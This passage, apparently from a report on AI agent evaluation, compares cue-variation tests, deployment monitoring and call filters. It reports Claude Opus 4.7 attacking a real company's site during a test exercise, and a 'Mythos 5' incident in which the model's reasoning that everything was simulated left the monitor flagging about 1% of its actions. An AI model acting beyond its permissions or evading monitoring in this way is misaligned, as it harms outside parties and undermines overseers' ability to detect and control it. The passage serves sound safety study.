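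Evaluators can also change one cue at a time and measure the effect, as peralice did. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In reruns from the original transcript, the model acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. When Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the rate was still about 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. A note from the operator cut it to zero. An evaluator would conclude that this model's rate depends on what it is told about permission, and that tests need to match deployment in that respect above all. But the method covers only the cues that someone thinks to vary. Anthropic had never tested an exercise with mixed signals of realism and no permitted solution,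 and noticed this gap only after the incidents.

Monitoring deployed runs avoids the problem of imitation because the users, attackers and tools are real. It also provides enough runs to measure small rates. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues for such auditing because tests before release can't fully predict how a system will behave in complex surroundings. However, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure and failures may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. For example, forty confirmed leaks could be a high or low rate, depending on the total number of runs and the number in which the agent had confidential data.

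The evaluator also has to divide the rate of confirmed violations by the monitor's sensitivity, the fraction of violations it catches. Forty confirmed leaks in a million runs mean a rate of about 0.008% if the monitor catches half of all leaks, and 0.04% if it catches a tenth. Evaluators usually measure sensitivity on staged violations, so the corrected rate still depends on how closely tests resemble deployment.

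A monitor's detection rate can also be very low for the worst cases. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had argued in its written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the incident involving an unreleased research model, the reasoning revealed the harm, so hiding it from the monitor would have made detection worse. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening.

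Deployment records also arrive late. They describe the previous version of the agent and earlier attackers, and they show a violation only after the harm has happened. A new model has no deployment records when it launches.

With a filter like Baheri and Wei's, the bound covers every model that can make only the permitted calls, including one that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. But the evaluator has to list everything a call can lead to. In Anthropic's exercises, that list would probably have left out reaching a real company, because the evaluators thought the machines had no internet access.
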